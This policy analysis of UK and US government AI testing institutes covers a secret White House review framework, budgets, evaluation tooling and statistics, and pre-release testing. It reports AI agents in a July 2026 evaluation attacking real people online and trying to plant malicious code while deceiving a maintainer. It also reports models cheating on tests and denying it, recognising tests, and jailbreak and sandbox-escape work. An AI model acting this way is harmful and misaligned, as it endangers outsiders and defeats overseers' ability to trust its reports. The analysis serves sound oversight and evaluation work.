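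The framework leaves out open models, according to the same sources, even though nobody can recall them after release. This omission matters less while closed models are more capable, because the government will usually have already reviewed a closed model with similar abilities. It would be a serious gap if an open model became the most capable.

Officials could defend keeping the exact cyber threshold secret, because a developer that knew it might adjust a model to score just below it. But as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the order classifies only the benchmarking process, not the framework itself. The need to hide a threshold doesn't explain why the public cannot read the rules on storage, confidentiality and choosing partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling".

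Smaller developers have a more practical complaint. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely excluded them and open-source companies from its preview. A start-up that expects to cross the threshold next year cannot prepare for the review if only its larger competitors have read the terms.

Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that by 3 September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over how little they had revealed about their testing. Six days later 28 groups, from Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, asked Trump to release the framework. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accepted that he might have to withhold some parts for national security but argued that Congress needed the rest while writing its own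 rules for frontier AI.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still found no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for trusted partners, and proposed that NIST publish some. The White House does not appear to have released the framework since.

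### The request to keep models from AISI

In September 2026 AISI lost early access to new American models, although it had not fallen out with the companies that made them. That month Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, and not to AISI. The company said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. On 22 September, the day Burnham met Trump at the United Nations, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

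Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that a British official had confirmed the story to Bloomberg. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to include the three models launched on 22 September, but neither company confirmed this to him.

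A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing models with partners, and added, "Because they're American companies". The first reason has some force, because a model that can find unknown flaws in American networks is dangerous until someone has fixed them, and every extra recipient adds a chance of a leak. It is a weaker reason for excluding AISI, which had already tested American systems alongside CAISI, and it no longer applies once a model is on public sale.

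The request also fits section 3(b), under which the US government sees a covered model before "other trusted partners" do. If the White House regarded AISI as one of those partners, it may have thought it was only applying its new policy. AISI would have seen the policy as ending an arrangement that the companies had voluntarily maintained for years.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It was probably longer, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by the time of the Politico report.

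AISI's access therefore depended on officials in Washington who had made no promise to the institute. Better clauses on lead time or safeguards in its memoranda would not have helped much, because Anthropic had far more to fear from the White House than from AISI. The reversal allows American companies to share models with AISI again, but does not oblige them to. An agreement between the two governments would not necessarily secure access either. They signed one in April 2024, under which their institutes would work together on testing, and it did not prevent the September request.

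## Staff, money, computing power and time

The quality of an institute's test depends on how many skilled people it can assign, how much computing power it can pay for and how many days it has with the model before release. CAISI, the US institute, has much less money and far fewer people than the UK's AISI, although most leading developers are American.

### What the two institutes have

The Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026 put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. In its last annual report before AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the UK science department, DSIT (2026), allocated AISI £240 million from its research budget for the four years to March 2030, an average of £60 million a year. That average is about $80 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which is consistent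 with the AP's ratio.

Congress's explanatory statement for fiscal year 2026, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, gave CAISI "up to" $10 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's actual funding for the year at about $15 million, because it also received a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, split over two years. By that estimate, AISI has between five and six times as much funding as CAISI.

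In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for AISI to pay for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If AISI spends this over the same four years, its average annual budget will rise to £90 million, or about $120 million. CAISI's $10 million would then be one-twelfth of that, and its $15 million one-eighth. The Associated Press appears to have used the older British figure.

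NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has little money to spare. Congress raised NIST's research account by $392 million in fiscal 2026, but budget slides from NIST (2026) imply that the whole increase went to projects Congress had chosen itself. Funding for NIST's own laboratories fell from $857 million to $844 million. CAISI also has to plan from year to year, whereas AISI can hire researchers with some confidence that it will have the money to pay them in 2029. The bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) for the fiscal year that began on 1 October was still a draft on 12 November.

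| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Regular funding | About £60 million ($80 million) a year on average | Up to $10 million a year |
| Additional funding | £120 million, announced October 2026 | $10 million loan over two years |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total |
| Work completed | More than 30 models tested by March 2026 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |

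Transformer gives no headcount for CAISI, but its comparison with AISI suggests a few dozen people. It describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, is the centre's head of AI safety. But a small team depends heavily on each specialist, and the Associated Press has reported departures from the centre.

AISI also pays less than the private sector, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical people into government. Researchers may accept the lower salary because they can test unreleased models from several competing companies, which they could not do at any one company. Keeping staff is harder, as the case of Geoffrey Irving shows. AISI listed Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist. By 13 October 2026 he was giving evidence to MPs as co-founder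 and chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution, according to the agenda for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026).

An institute's computing needs depend on whether the model is closed or open-weight. A closed model usually runs on its developer's machines, so the institute needs enough paid or free use of it, plus ordinary servers for the simulated networks and tools that the model works with. The institute has to run an open-weight model itself, on expensive specialised chips. Britain has been building public computers that could run such models. The Isambard-AI supercomputer opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025, and DSIT has committed £1 billion to increasing the capacity of the national AI research resource twentyfold. Other researchers also use these machines, so AISI cannot count on them being free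 when a model arrives. In the United States, some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to another department, such as the Department of Energy, which has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

### How a shortage weakens a test

Testers with too little computing power make fewer attempts at each task and can miss abilities that appear only occasionally. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 5 per cent for one attempt, 40 per cent for ten and more than 99 per cent for a hundred. A tester with enough computing power for only one attempt will probably record a failure, even though a criminal with enough for a hundred will probably succeed.

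Elicitation is weaker when an institute has too few staff, because somebody has to give the model suitable tools, read the records of its failures, work out whether the tool or the model was at fault, and try again. Testing safeguards also takes a lot of labour. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times feature, describes four AISI experts working together to trick one chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. An institute with a few dozen people cannot do this for every dangerous subject and every new model.

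A shortage of specialists can leave a whole risk area untested. Extra programmers can't replace a microbiologist who knows where novices usually fail in a protocol. If the only suitable person is busy with another company's model, the institute has to skip the subject or rely on multiple-choice questions that a computer can mark. If the report lists only the completed tests, readers may assume the model is safe in areas nobody examined.

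CAISI's small size may affect its results, though the evidence is indirect. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This fits the two institutes' difference in resources, but CAISI may have reported problems privately or in classified form, so the count does not show how much it found.

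### How long testers get

Few testing windows have been made public in days, and neither the access agreements nor Executive Order 14409 sets a published minimum. The clearest case is Mythos 5.1, for which AISI's window was zero days. The 17-day interruption of AISI's early access that autumn does not show how long the institute normally gets to test.

The administration took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in June. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, according to Transformer. Chris Fall, then its director, was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities, but the centre's evaluations appear to have had little influence on the decision. Lack of time may not have been the reason, since several more senior officials were competing to make the decision. Still, officials who have to act within days can use only the results that already exist.

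Publishing the start and end dates of testing would show readers whether it lasted a weekend or a month, and would reveal little about the model.

### An illustrative test budget

The numbers in this example are invented. An institute gets a model 30 days before release. It spends five days connecting the model to its tools and checking that they work, and the last five analysing the results and writing the report. That leaves 20 days for running the tests.

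The institute wants ten attempts at each of its 200 tasks, or 2,000 in all. In the first version, an attempt takes six hours and costs $50. In the second, the model works as an agent on much longer projects, and an attempt takes five days and costs $2,000.

| | Six-hour tasks | Five-day tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $50 | $2,000 |
| Cost per model | $100,000 | $4 million |
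| Simultaneous runs needed to finish in 20 days | 25 | 500 |
| Yearly cost at one model a month | $1.2 million | $48 million |

CAISI could afford the first version. The second, excluding salaries, would cost almost five times CAISI's yearly appropriation and about 60 per cent of AISI's average budget before the new funding.

Time may be a tighter limit than money. If the developer allows only 25 simultaneous runs, the institute can finish 100 of the five-day attempts in 20 days. These would cost only $200,000, but the institute would have to choose between trying ten tasks ten times each and trying a hundred tasks once each. The first option leaves most of the subjects untested, while the second will often miss an ability that appears in one attempt out of twenty. More money would not help unless the developer also allowed more runs at once or more days.

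Shortening the window reduces testing time by a larger proportion, because the preparation and the report still take ten days. Halving the window to 15 days leaves five days for testing, a quarter of the original testing time. The institute could then complete only 25 of the long attempts. With a ten-day window, it would have to start testing before it had checked its tools, or deliver the report after the release.

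Longer tasks also take more staff time. Suppose testers read the records of one attempt in ten, spending two hours on each record for short tasks and ten hours for long ones. To finish in the roughly 14 working days available, they would need about four people for the short tasks and about 18 for the full set of long tasks, which might be half of CAISI's staff. Other AI models can do some of the reading, but people still have to check the models' judgements on the results that matter most.

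More frequent releases would increase all these needs. AISI had tested more than 30 models by March 2026, about one a month since it opened, but Anthropic and OpenAI launched three on 22 September alone. At two models a month, the five-day tasks in the example would cost $96 million a year, and the testing windows would overlap, so the institute would need a second team as well as more computing power. It could instead give some releases only a quick check and save the full test for models that seem to be a large advance. This is probably unavoidable, but it means guessing how capable a model is before testing it properly.

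### Ways to add capacity

Governments can relax their hiring rules for specialists by appointing them faster or paying them above the normal scale. As evidence of AISI's success, Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite an account of urgent and specialist hiring for a government priority by the Civil Service Commission, which oversees recruitment on merit. Relaxing the rules addresses the most important shortage, experienced staff, who also make better use of limited computing. But quick appointments get less scrutiny, and even a generous public salary will not match an AI company's pay and shares. An institute that hires this way should expect to replace people often.

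Secondments can fill a particular gap sooner. DSIT already brings in outside experts through its Expert Exchange Programme. An engineer on loan from an AI company would know how to get the best from current models, but would also see competitors' unreleased work and then return to an employer with an interest in it. Barring the engineer from working on competitors' models or their own employer's would reduce that risk, but applying both rules would leave them little to test. Borrowing staff from universities and non-profits is safer, though fewer people there have worked on the newest models.

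Developers could pay for the computing. OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate body that will use AI to detect biological threats. That is nearly as much as AISI's original four-year budget. Credits on this scale would easily cover the model use in the example, but they would not give testers any more days. They would also be another favour that the companies could withdraw. A fixed allowance for several years, which the company could not cut off during a test, would be better than credits that it renews for each model.

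Outside evaluators, such as the British firms Apollo Research and Faculty AI, could take over some routine work. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license independent organisations to audit models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Auditors that depend on developers for business have a reason to be lenient, and many will lack the clearances for weapons work. CAISI would also have to assign staff to supervise the auditors, which might leave it with fewer testers in the first years.

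The largest proposal for CAISI itself is in the same draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), which would authorise $100 million for the centre, according to Transformer. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The two representatives have not introduced the bill, and it has almost no chance of passing in this Congress because its clause overriding state AI laws is too broad for most Democrats. Even if the money came, a centre of a few dozen people would struggle to spend ten times its present appropriation well in the first year.

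A smaller bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its role into law. Supporters wanted more, but a House rule stopped them from exceeding the ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that with $20 million the centre could do its current work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

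More money has some support outside the committees. House members asked for full funding of NIST's AI work in an April letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), and OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. For now the $20 million looks more useful than the $100 million, because it has a better chance of passing and a legal footing would help CAISI to recruit. It would pay for more testers and many more six-hour tasks, but not for the five-day tasks on a new model every month. CAISI would also still have to ask each developer for the time to run the five-day tasks.

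## Building the tests: software, measurement methods and a secure environment

Before a model arrives, an institute needs a set of test tasks, software that can run them thousands of times, statistical methods for interpreting the scores, and isolated computers where an AI agent can practise attacks without harming anyone. AISI has published much of its work in these areas, including an account of how one of its tests went wrong in July 2026.

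### One task in Inspect

AISI runs nearly all of its automated evaluations on Inspect, a software framework that it wrote and later released for anyone to use, according to the framework's creator, JJ Allaire, in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*. AISI's documentation says that an Inspect evaluation combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. One example is a capture-the-flag challenge, a hacking exercise in which the player has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag.

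1. The dataset holds the challenges. Each has an input, which is the instruction for the model, and a target, which is the correct flag.
2. The solver gets an answer out of the model. For a factual question, it only has to send the question and collect the reply. For a hacking challenge, it runs the model as an agent, which issues a command, sees the result and chooses the next command until it submits a flag or uses up its budget. In its first published tests, AISI (2024) gave models a command line, a Python interpreter and file editing, plus specialist hacking software for the harder challenges.
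3. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine, which keeps them away from the institute's other computers.
4. The scorer compares the submitted text with the flag. The flag is the same every time, so a simple program can do this.
5. Inspect saves a log of the run, which staff can open in a viewer or turn into tables for analysis.

Many dangerous abilities can't be tested by checking for a flag. A task that asks why a laboratory procedure failed, for example, has many acceptable answers. Inspect can then use a second model to grade the answer against a reference answer. This saves specialists' time but adds the grader's mistakes to the measurement. The AI Security Institute has published a statistical framework for estimating the grader's reliability during the evaluation itself.

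Testers can run the same task on another company's model by changing one setting. This makes scores easier to compare, although a set of tools that suits one model may limit another's performance.

Other evaluators have adopted Inspect. Apollo Research gave up its own framework after a three-month trial, according to AISI, and METR, the non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, built its testing platform on Inspect. Other governments use it, and Allaire said that Anthropic and Google DeepMind do too. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made tests. Sharing the software lets a developer or a foreign institute repeat AISI's work instead of simply trusting its results. But a bug in Inspect could affect the developer, the institute and the outside evaluator at once, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

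In June 2026 AISI released its Engineering Playbook, which describes the rest of the equipment. It has five layers:

- Evaluate is the testing framework.
- Isolate covers sandboxes, with containment that matches the risk of the work.
- Connect sits between researchers and the companies' models, so that the institute can audit requests and control costs.
- Run provides the researcher's machine, data and computing.
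- Scale lets the institute host the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer.

AISI took two years to build this and suggests that other organisations can use it to build "their own AISI". A new institute could probably save many months of engineering that way, but it would still have to find its own specialists and persuade developers to share their models.

### What a score means

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of ten hacking tasks and succeeds in 50 of the 100 attempts. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, and the 95 per cent range would be about 40 to 60 per cent. But if the model solved five of the tasks every time and never solved the other five, the repeated attempts add almost no information, and the institute effectively has ten observations. The standard error rises to about 16 points, and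 the model's success rate on other tasks of this kind could plausibly be from about 20 to 80 per cent.

A new model may score higher than the last one only because it happens to suit the chosen tasks. An institute that ignores this may wrongly report that the new model is better. AISI's tool HiBayES addresses this by using hierarchical Bayesian models, which represent attempts, tasks and groups of tasks as separate levels. These statistical models can't make up for having too few tasks, but they show the resulting uncertainty.

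AISI's optstop, released in 2026, helps reduce the number of repeated attempts. It keeps running tests where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. The threshold for stopping has to be strict for dangerous abilities, because a model that fails 20 times out of 20 could still have a true success rate as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 100 straight failures, that upper limit falls to about 3 per cent.

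Even a precise score can be wrong because of what happened during the run. A missing file may make a task impossible, which makes the model look weaker than it is, or the agent may find a shortcut and get the flag without doing the hacking, which makes the model look stronger. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Staff have to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agents did, but nobody can read thousands of long ones in full. AISI's Inspect Scout helps analyse them, and its newer tool Transect points evaluators to the parts worth investigating and lets them check their interpretation against the original record.

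Elicitation adds further uncertainty. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes evaluations as establishing a lower bound, since a model that completes a task can do at least that much but may be capable of more. Testers can measure how much a score depends on the set-up by comparing the same model's scores on the same tasks with a basic set-up and an improved one. AISI published a protocol for such experiments in 2025.

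The computing budget needs the same treatment. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual limits on an agent's computation changed its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve and the apparent speed of progress. The speed of progress matters most to ministers. If an institute tested last year's model with a small budget and this year's with a large one, part of the measured improvement comes from the larger budget. The institute can correct this by retesting the old model with the larger budget, provided the developer still offers that model.

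Tests also become too easy as models improve. In May 2024 the best models solved just over half of a set of hacking challenges meant for high-school students. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that by December 2026 two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest simulated network that AISI had built. When a model completes a test, the institute learns that the model has the ability but not how far it extends, and has to build a harder test before the next release.

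In the United States, NIST published draft guidance in January 2026 on choosing and running automated benchmarks, and on analysing and reporting the results. But the guidance is general, so outsiders can't learn from it how CAISI tests a particular model. After CAISI announced a new round of voluntary testing that spring, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear which standards the centre would use. CAISI has good reason to keep the questions in a weapons test secret, but it could publish how many attempts and how large a budget a model gets without helping anyone build a weapon.

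### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, traced it to a cyber evaluation in which agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. This behaviour had begun on 25 July. Staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert.

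AISI had been comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with an existing one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. In ten of those runs, it found 19 actions outside the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who approved changes to it. That person rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it and that preventing it had depended on human vigilance.

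Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21 per cent) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3 per cent) were affected. These percentages are poor estimates of how often either model would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and used things an earlier agent had left online. The runs were therefore not independent, which undermines both the usual statistics and the security of the test.

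No agent broke out of the sandbox. AISI had prepared for that danger, and in March had published a benchmark that measures whether agents can escape. But in this test, AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. The developers' cyber safeguards were also off.

AISI identified several causes beyond these two settings. The agents pursued a difficult goal persistently, and nobody had told them not to target people outside the exercise. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task by the intended route. That may have encouraged it to look for another, although other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. AISI also had no dedicated monitoring of the evaluation as it ran. Its general security systems raised the alarm three days after the behaviour began.

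AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited the decision quickly enough. It could have used the finer network controls that it already had in all its other evaluations. Its Playbook, released five weeks earlier, recommended matching containment to the risk.

Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to advertise the developers' models. That is hard to believe of this incident, because AISI designed and ran the test and its account is largely about its own mistakes.

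Planning the tests without internet access would not have been enough either, because a configuration error can leave them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber tests built by an outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but missed the fourth because the search left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which its software flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other cases as severe. After the July incident, AISI promised to audit its past evaluations.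 Anthropic's experience suggests that the hardest part will be making sure the audit includes every relevant run.

### The pause and the repairs

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them. It would control internet access more tightly and require a reason for granting it. It would monitor evaluations live and be able to flag or block actions outside the task. It would also redesign its evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and add checks that each task can be solved as intended.

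On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had made all three changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most evaluation activity that week. AISI called this the first phase and said that work on its security would continue. In August, it had said that it intended to have METR independently review the work, which would be a useful check on whether the new controls work as described.

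The pause also had a downside for the public, because for about two months AISI could not run its riskiest cyber tests on any new model, however early the developer offered it. Continuing without a pause would have been worse, because a second incident involving real victims could have persuaded developers to stop supplying models without safeguards.

### Realistic tests and safe ones

Testers have several ways to handle the internet, and each gives up something.

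| Set-up | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No connection | Protects outsiders best | The agent lacks tools and information that an attacker would have |
| Approved sites only | The agent can fetch common tools | A useful site may also let it contact people |
| Simulated internet | The agent can attack invented people and companies | Expensive to build, and the agent may recognise it |
| Open internet | Closest to a real attack | The agent can harm outsiders or look up the answer |

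Simulation makes test results harder to interpret, though it seems an obvious compromise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

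Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model had realised that nothing was real. This seems right, given how unreliably the models judged what was real. For the same reason, testers cannot rely on an agent to hold back when real people are involved. As AISI (2026) put it in its summary of the investigation, a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

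The case for open internet access now looks weak for most hacking tests. AISI wanted the agents to be able to download tools, and it can provide most of those in advance or through a read-only connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Restricted tests will leave some ability unmeasured, because a skilled attacker often needs something nobody thought to supply. AISI could estimate how much by running harmless tasks with and without a wider connection and comparing the scores. If the difference is large, the published results should mention it, or readers will take a score from a restricted test as the model's limit.

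## Running a test before release, from first access to the report

Once a developer gives an institute access to an unreleased model, the institute has a limited number of days to run its prepared tests and produce findings. AISI's reports and developers' system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models, show roughly how the testing works.

| Step | Main choice | Usual mistake | Visible sign |
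|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the scope | Abilities, safeguards or unprompted behaviour | Testing whatever is ready | No list of what the testers left out |
| Receive a checkpoint | Early or near-final, with or without safeguards | Counting refusals as inability | A low score and many refusals |
| Confirm the version | Trust the developer's label or check it | Recording only the product name | Different scores under one name |
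| Run automated tasks | More tasks, more attempts or longer runs | Accepting the automatic marks | A captured flag with no attack before it |
| Bring in experts | Specialists who judge answers, or novices who try to use them | Consulting specialists only at the end | A score, but no view on whether the answers would work |
| Attack the safeguards | How much of the safeguards the testers can see | Stopping after a few refusals | "No jailbreak found", with no hours given |
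| Compare with earlier models | Old scores or fresh runs | Giving the new model a bigger budget | A chart without budgets or attempt counts |
| Brief the developer | Each finding at once, or a checked set at the end | Saving a serious flaw for the final report | A briefing just before the launch |
| Write up | How much to publish | Leaving out the test conditions | "Could not", with no number of attempts |

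The steps overlap in practice. Specialists may start attacking the safeguards while the automated tasks are still running, and testers who see an odd score may have to go back and check which version of the model they are testing.

### From the scope to the scores

A short window rarely leaves time to test a model's abilities, its safeguards and its unprompted behaviour (what it does when nobody has told it to do harm). AISI's published pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra mainly covered unprompted behaviour. In its summary in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI warned that the tests covered only "a small band of undesired behaviors" and could have missed others.

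A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from one point in its development. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, tested the ability of two checkpoints of Astra, one of which would not refuse biological questions. It also tested two configurations with safeguards. It left refused questions out of its accuracy scores so that refusals would not count as wrong answers. This correction is reasonable, but it can inflate the score of a model that mostly refuses questions it would have got wrong.

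Confirming the version is harder with a closed model, because the tester cannot inspect the weights on the developer's machines. To check for changes, the tester can run a small fixed set of tasks on the first day and again on the last. If the scores move by more than chance would explain, somebody has probably changed the model or its settings. Settings can be wrong even when the tester has the right model. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, 19 days after the release because it had misconfigured the test.

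The automated tasks, which AISI runs on Inspect, produce most of the numerical results, but they also produce false successes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models in AISI's July 2026 study of cheating cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Testers therefore can't rely on an agent's own account of how it got the flag.

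A model can pass a test without showing the skill being tested, even when it hasn't exactly cheated. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra failed to exploit the software flaw it had been given and broke in using a different published flaw from its memory. The test was supposed to measure whether the model could turn an unfamiliar flaw into an attack, so OpenAI warned that Astra's perfect score on that set might be inflated.

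Specialists can catch mistakes that an automatic grader misses. OpenAI set Astra to attack a widely used browser, and it produced a working attack after 29 hours. The company's experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The correction made little difference to the conclusion, but it could easily have reversed it.

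SecureBio's expert reviewers examined an Astra answer that had received full marks on a test about evading biological screening. They had doubts about its efficiency and reliability, and did not determine whether it would work in practice. Reporting only the score would have made the model look more dangerous than the evidence supported.

### Attacking, comparing and briefing

OpenAI let four private organisations attack Astra's safeguards and told them which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met the company's criteria, which required the attack to get past its policies without making the model much less capable. OpenAI also estimated that one part of its automated attacks used 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. Such figures help readers judge how much effort went into a test, but they don't measure skill. In February 2026 AISI published an automated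 technique that produces jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a safeguard tested only by people typing prompts has not had the hardest test available.

A new model can be hard to compare with an earlier one, even when the developer still offers the earlier model, because testers may never have had the same access to it. Apollo Research could read Astra's written reasoning but not that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 when measuring how often the models recognised that they were being tested.

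The institute also has to decide how soon to brief the developer, since an early warning may be wrong but waiting may leave no time for a fix. A sensible rule is to report serious safeguard failures the same day and hold comparisons until someone has checked them. OpenAI asks its outside red-teamers for the full record of an attack so that it can reproduce the attack. A government institute can usually share such a record without revealing the rest of its test questions.

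The last step is to decide who may read the results. Until December 2025, AISI shared them mainly within government and with AI companies, as it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### The joint tests of 2024

The British and American governments reached an agreement in April 2024, and late that year their institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

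AISI published the institutes' full account of the Claude tests on 19 November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model on 22 October. It published the full account of the o1 tests on 18 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released that model on 5 December. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a summary of AISI's findings on the day of the release, when customers were deciding whether to use the model.

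The 2024 scores don't show what current models can do, since AISI wrote in 2026 that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. The tests matter more as a precedent, because they showed that two governments could examine the same unreleased American model with its developer's consent. The White House's request of September 2026 therefore looks like a larger break with past practice.

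### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company decided not to make it generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

The first was a set of capture-the-flag challenges at four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". At the two harder levels, AISI averaged about five runs per model, each with up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview succeeded on the expert tasks 73 per cent of the time. No model had completed any of them before April 2025.

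The second was a pair of simulated networks. One, "The Last Ones", represents a company's network, and an attack on it takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking full control. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. It gave Mythos Preview ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 | 10 |
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 22 | 16 |
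| Full takeovers | 3 | 0 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The average number of steps completed is more useful for comparing the models because it also includes unfinished attempts.

AISI marked on its chart where its samples for older models became smaller. It ran three of these models 15 times with up to 10 million tokens but only five times with up to 100 million, and it never gave GPT-4o more than 10 million.

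The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, and AISI did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network, but could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The scores were still rising at 100 million tokens, so an attacker who could afford more tokens would probably have done better than AISI.

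### Ten failures and the words "could not"

AISI also reported that Mythos Preview "could not complete" its other network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The institute added that this did not necessarily show the model was weak at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

Suppose that AISI made ten independent attempts, as it did on The Last Ones, and all ten failed. The highest success rate compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is the rate *p* at which ten failures in a row would still happen 5 per cent of the time:

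(1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup> ≈ 0.26.

A model that succeeds about one time in four could therefore fail every attempt in the test. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts with the model would have a 95 per cent chance of getting in at least once. To bring the upper limit on the success rate below 5 per cent, the institute would need 59 failures in a row, and 299 to bring it below 1 per cent. That many attempts are feasible for short tasks but usually not for attacks that run for days.

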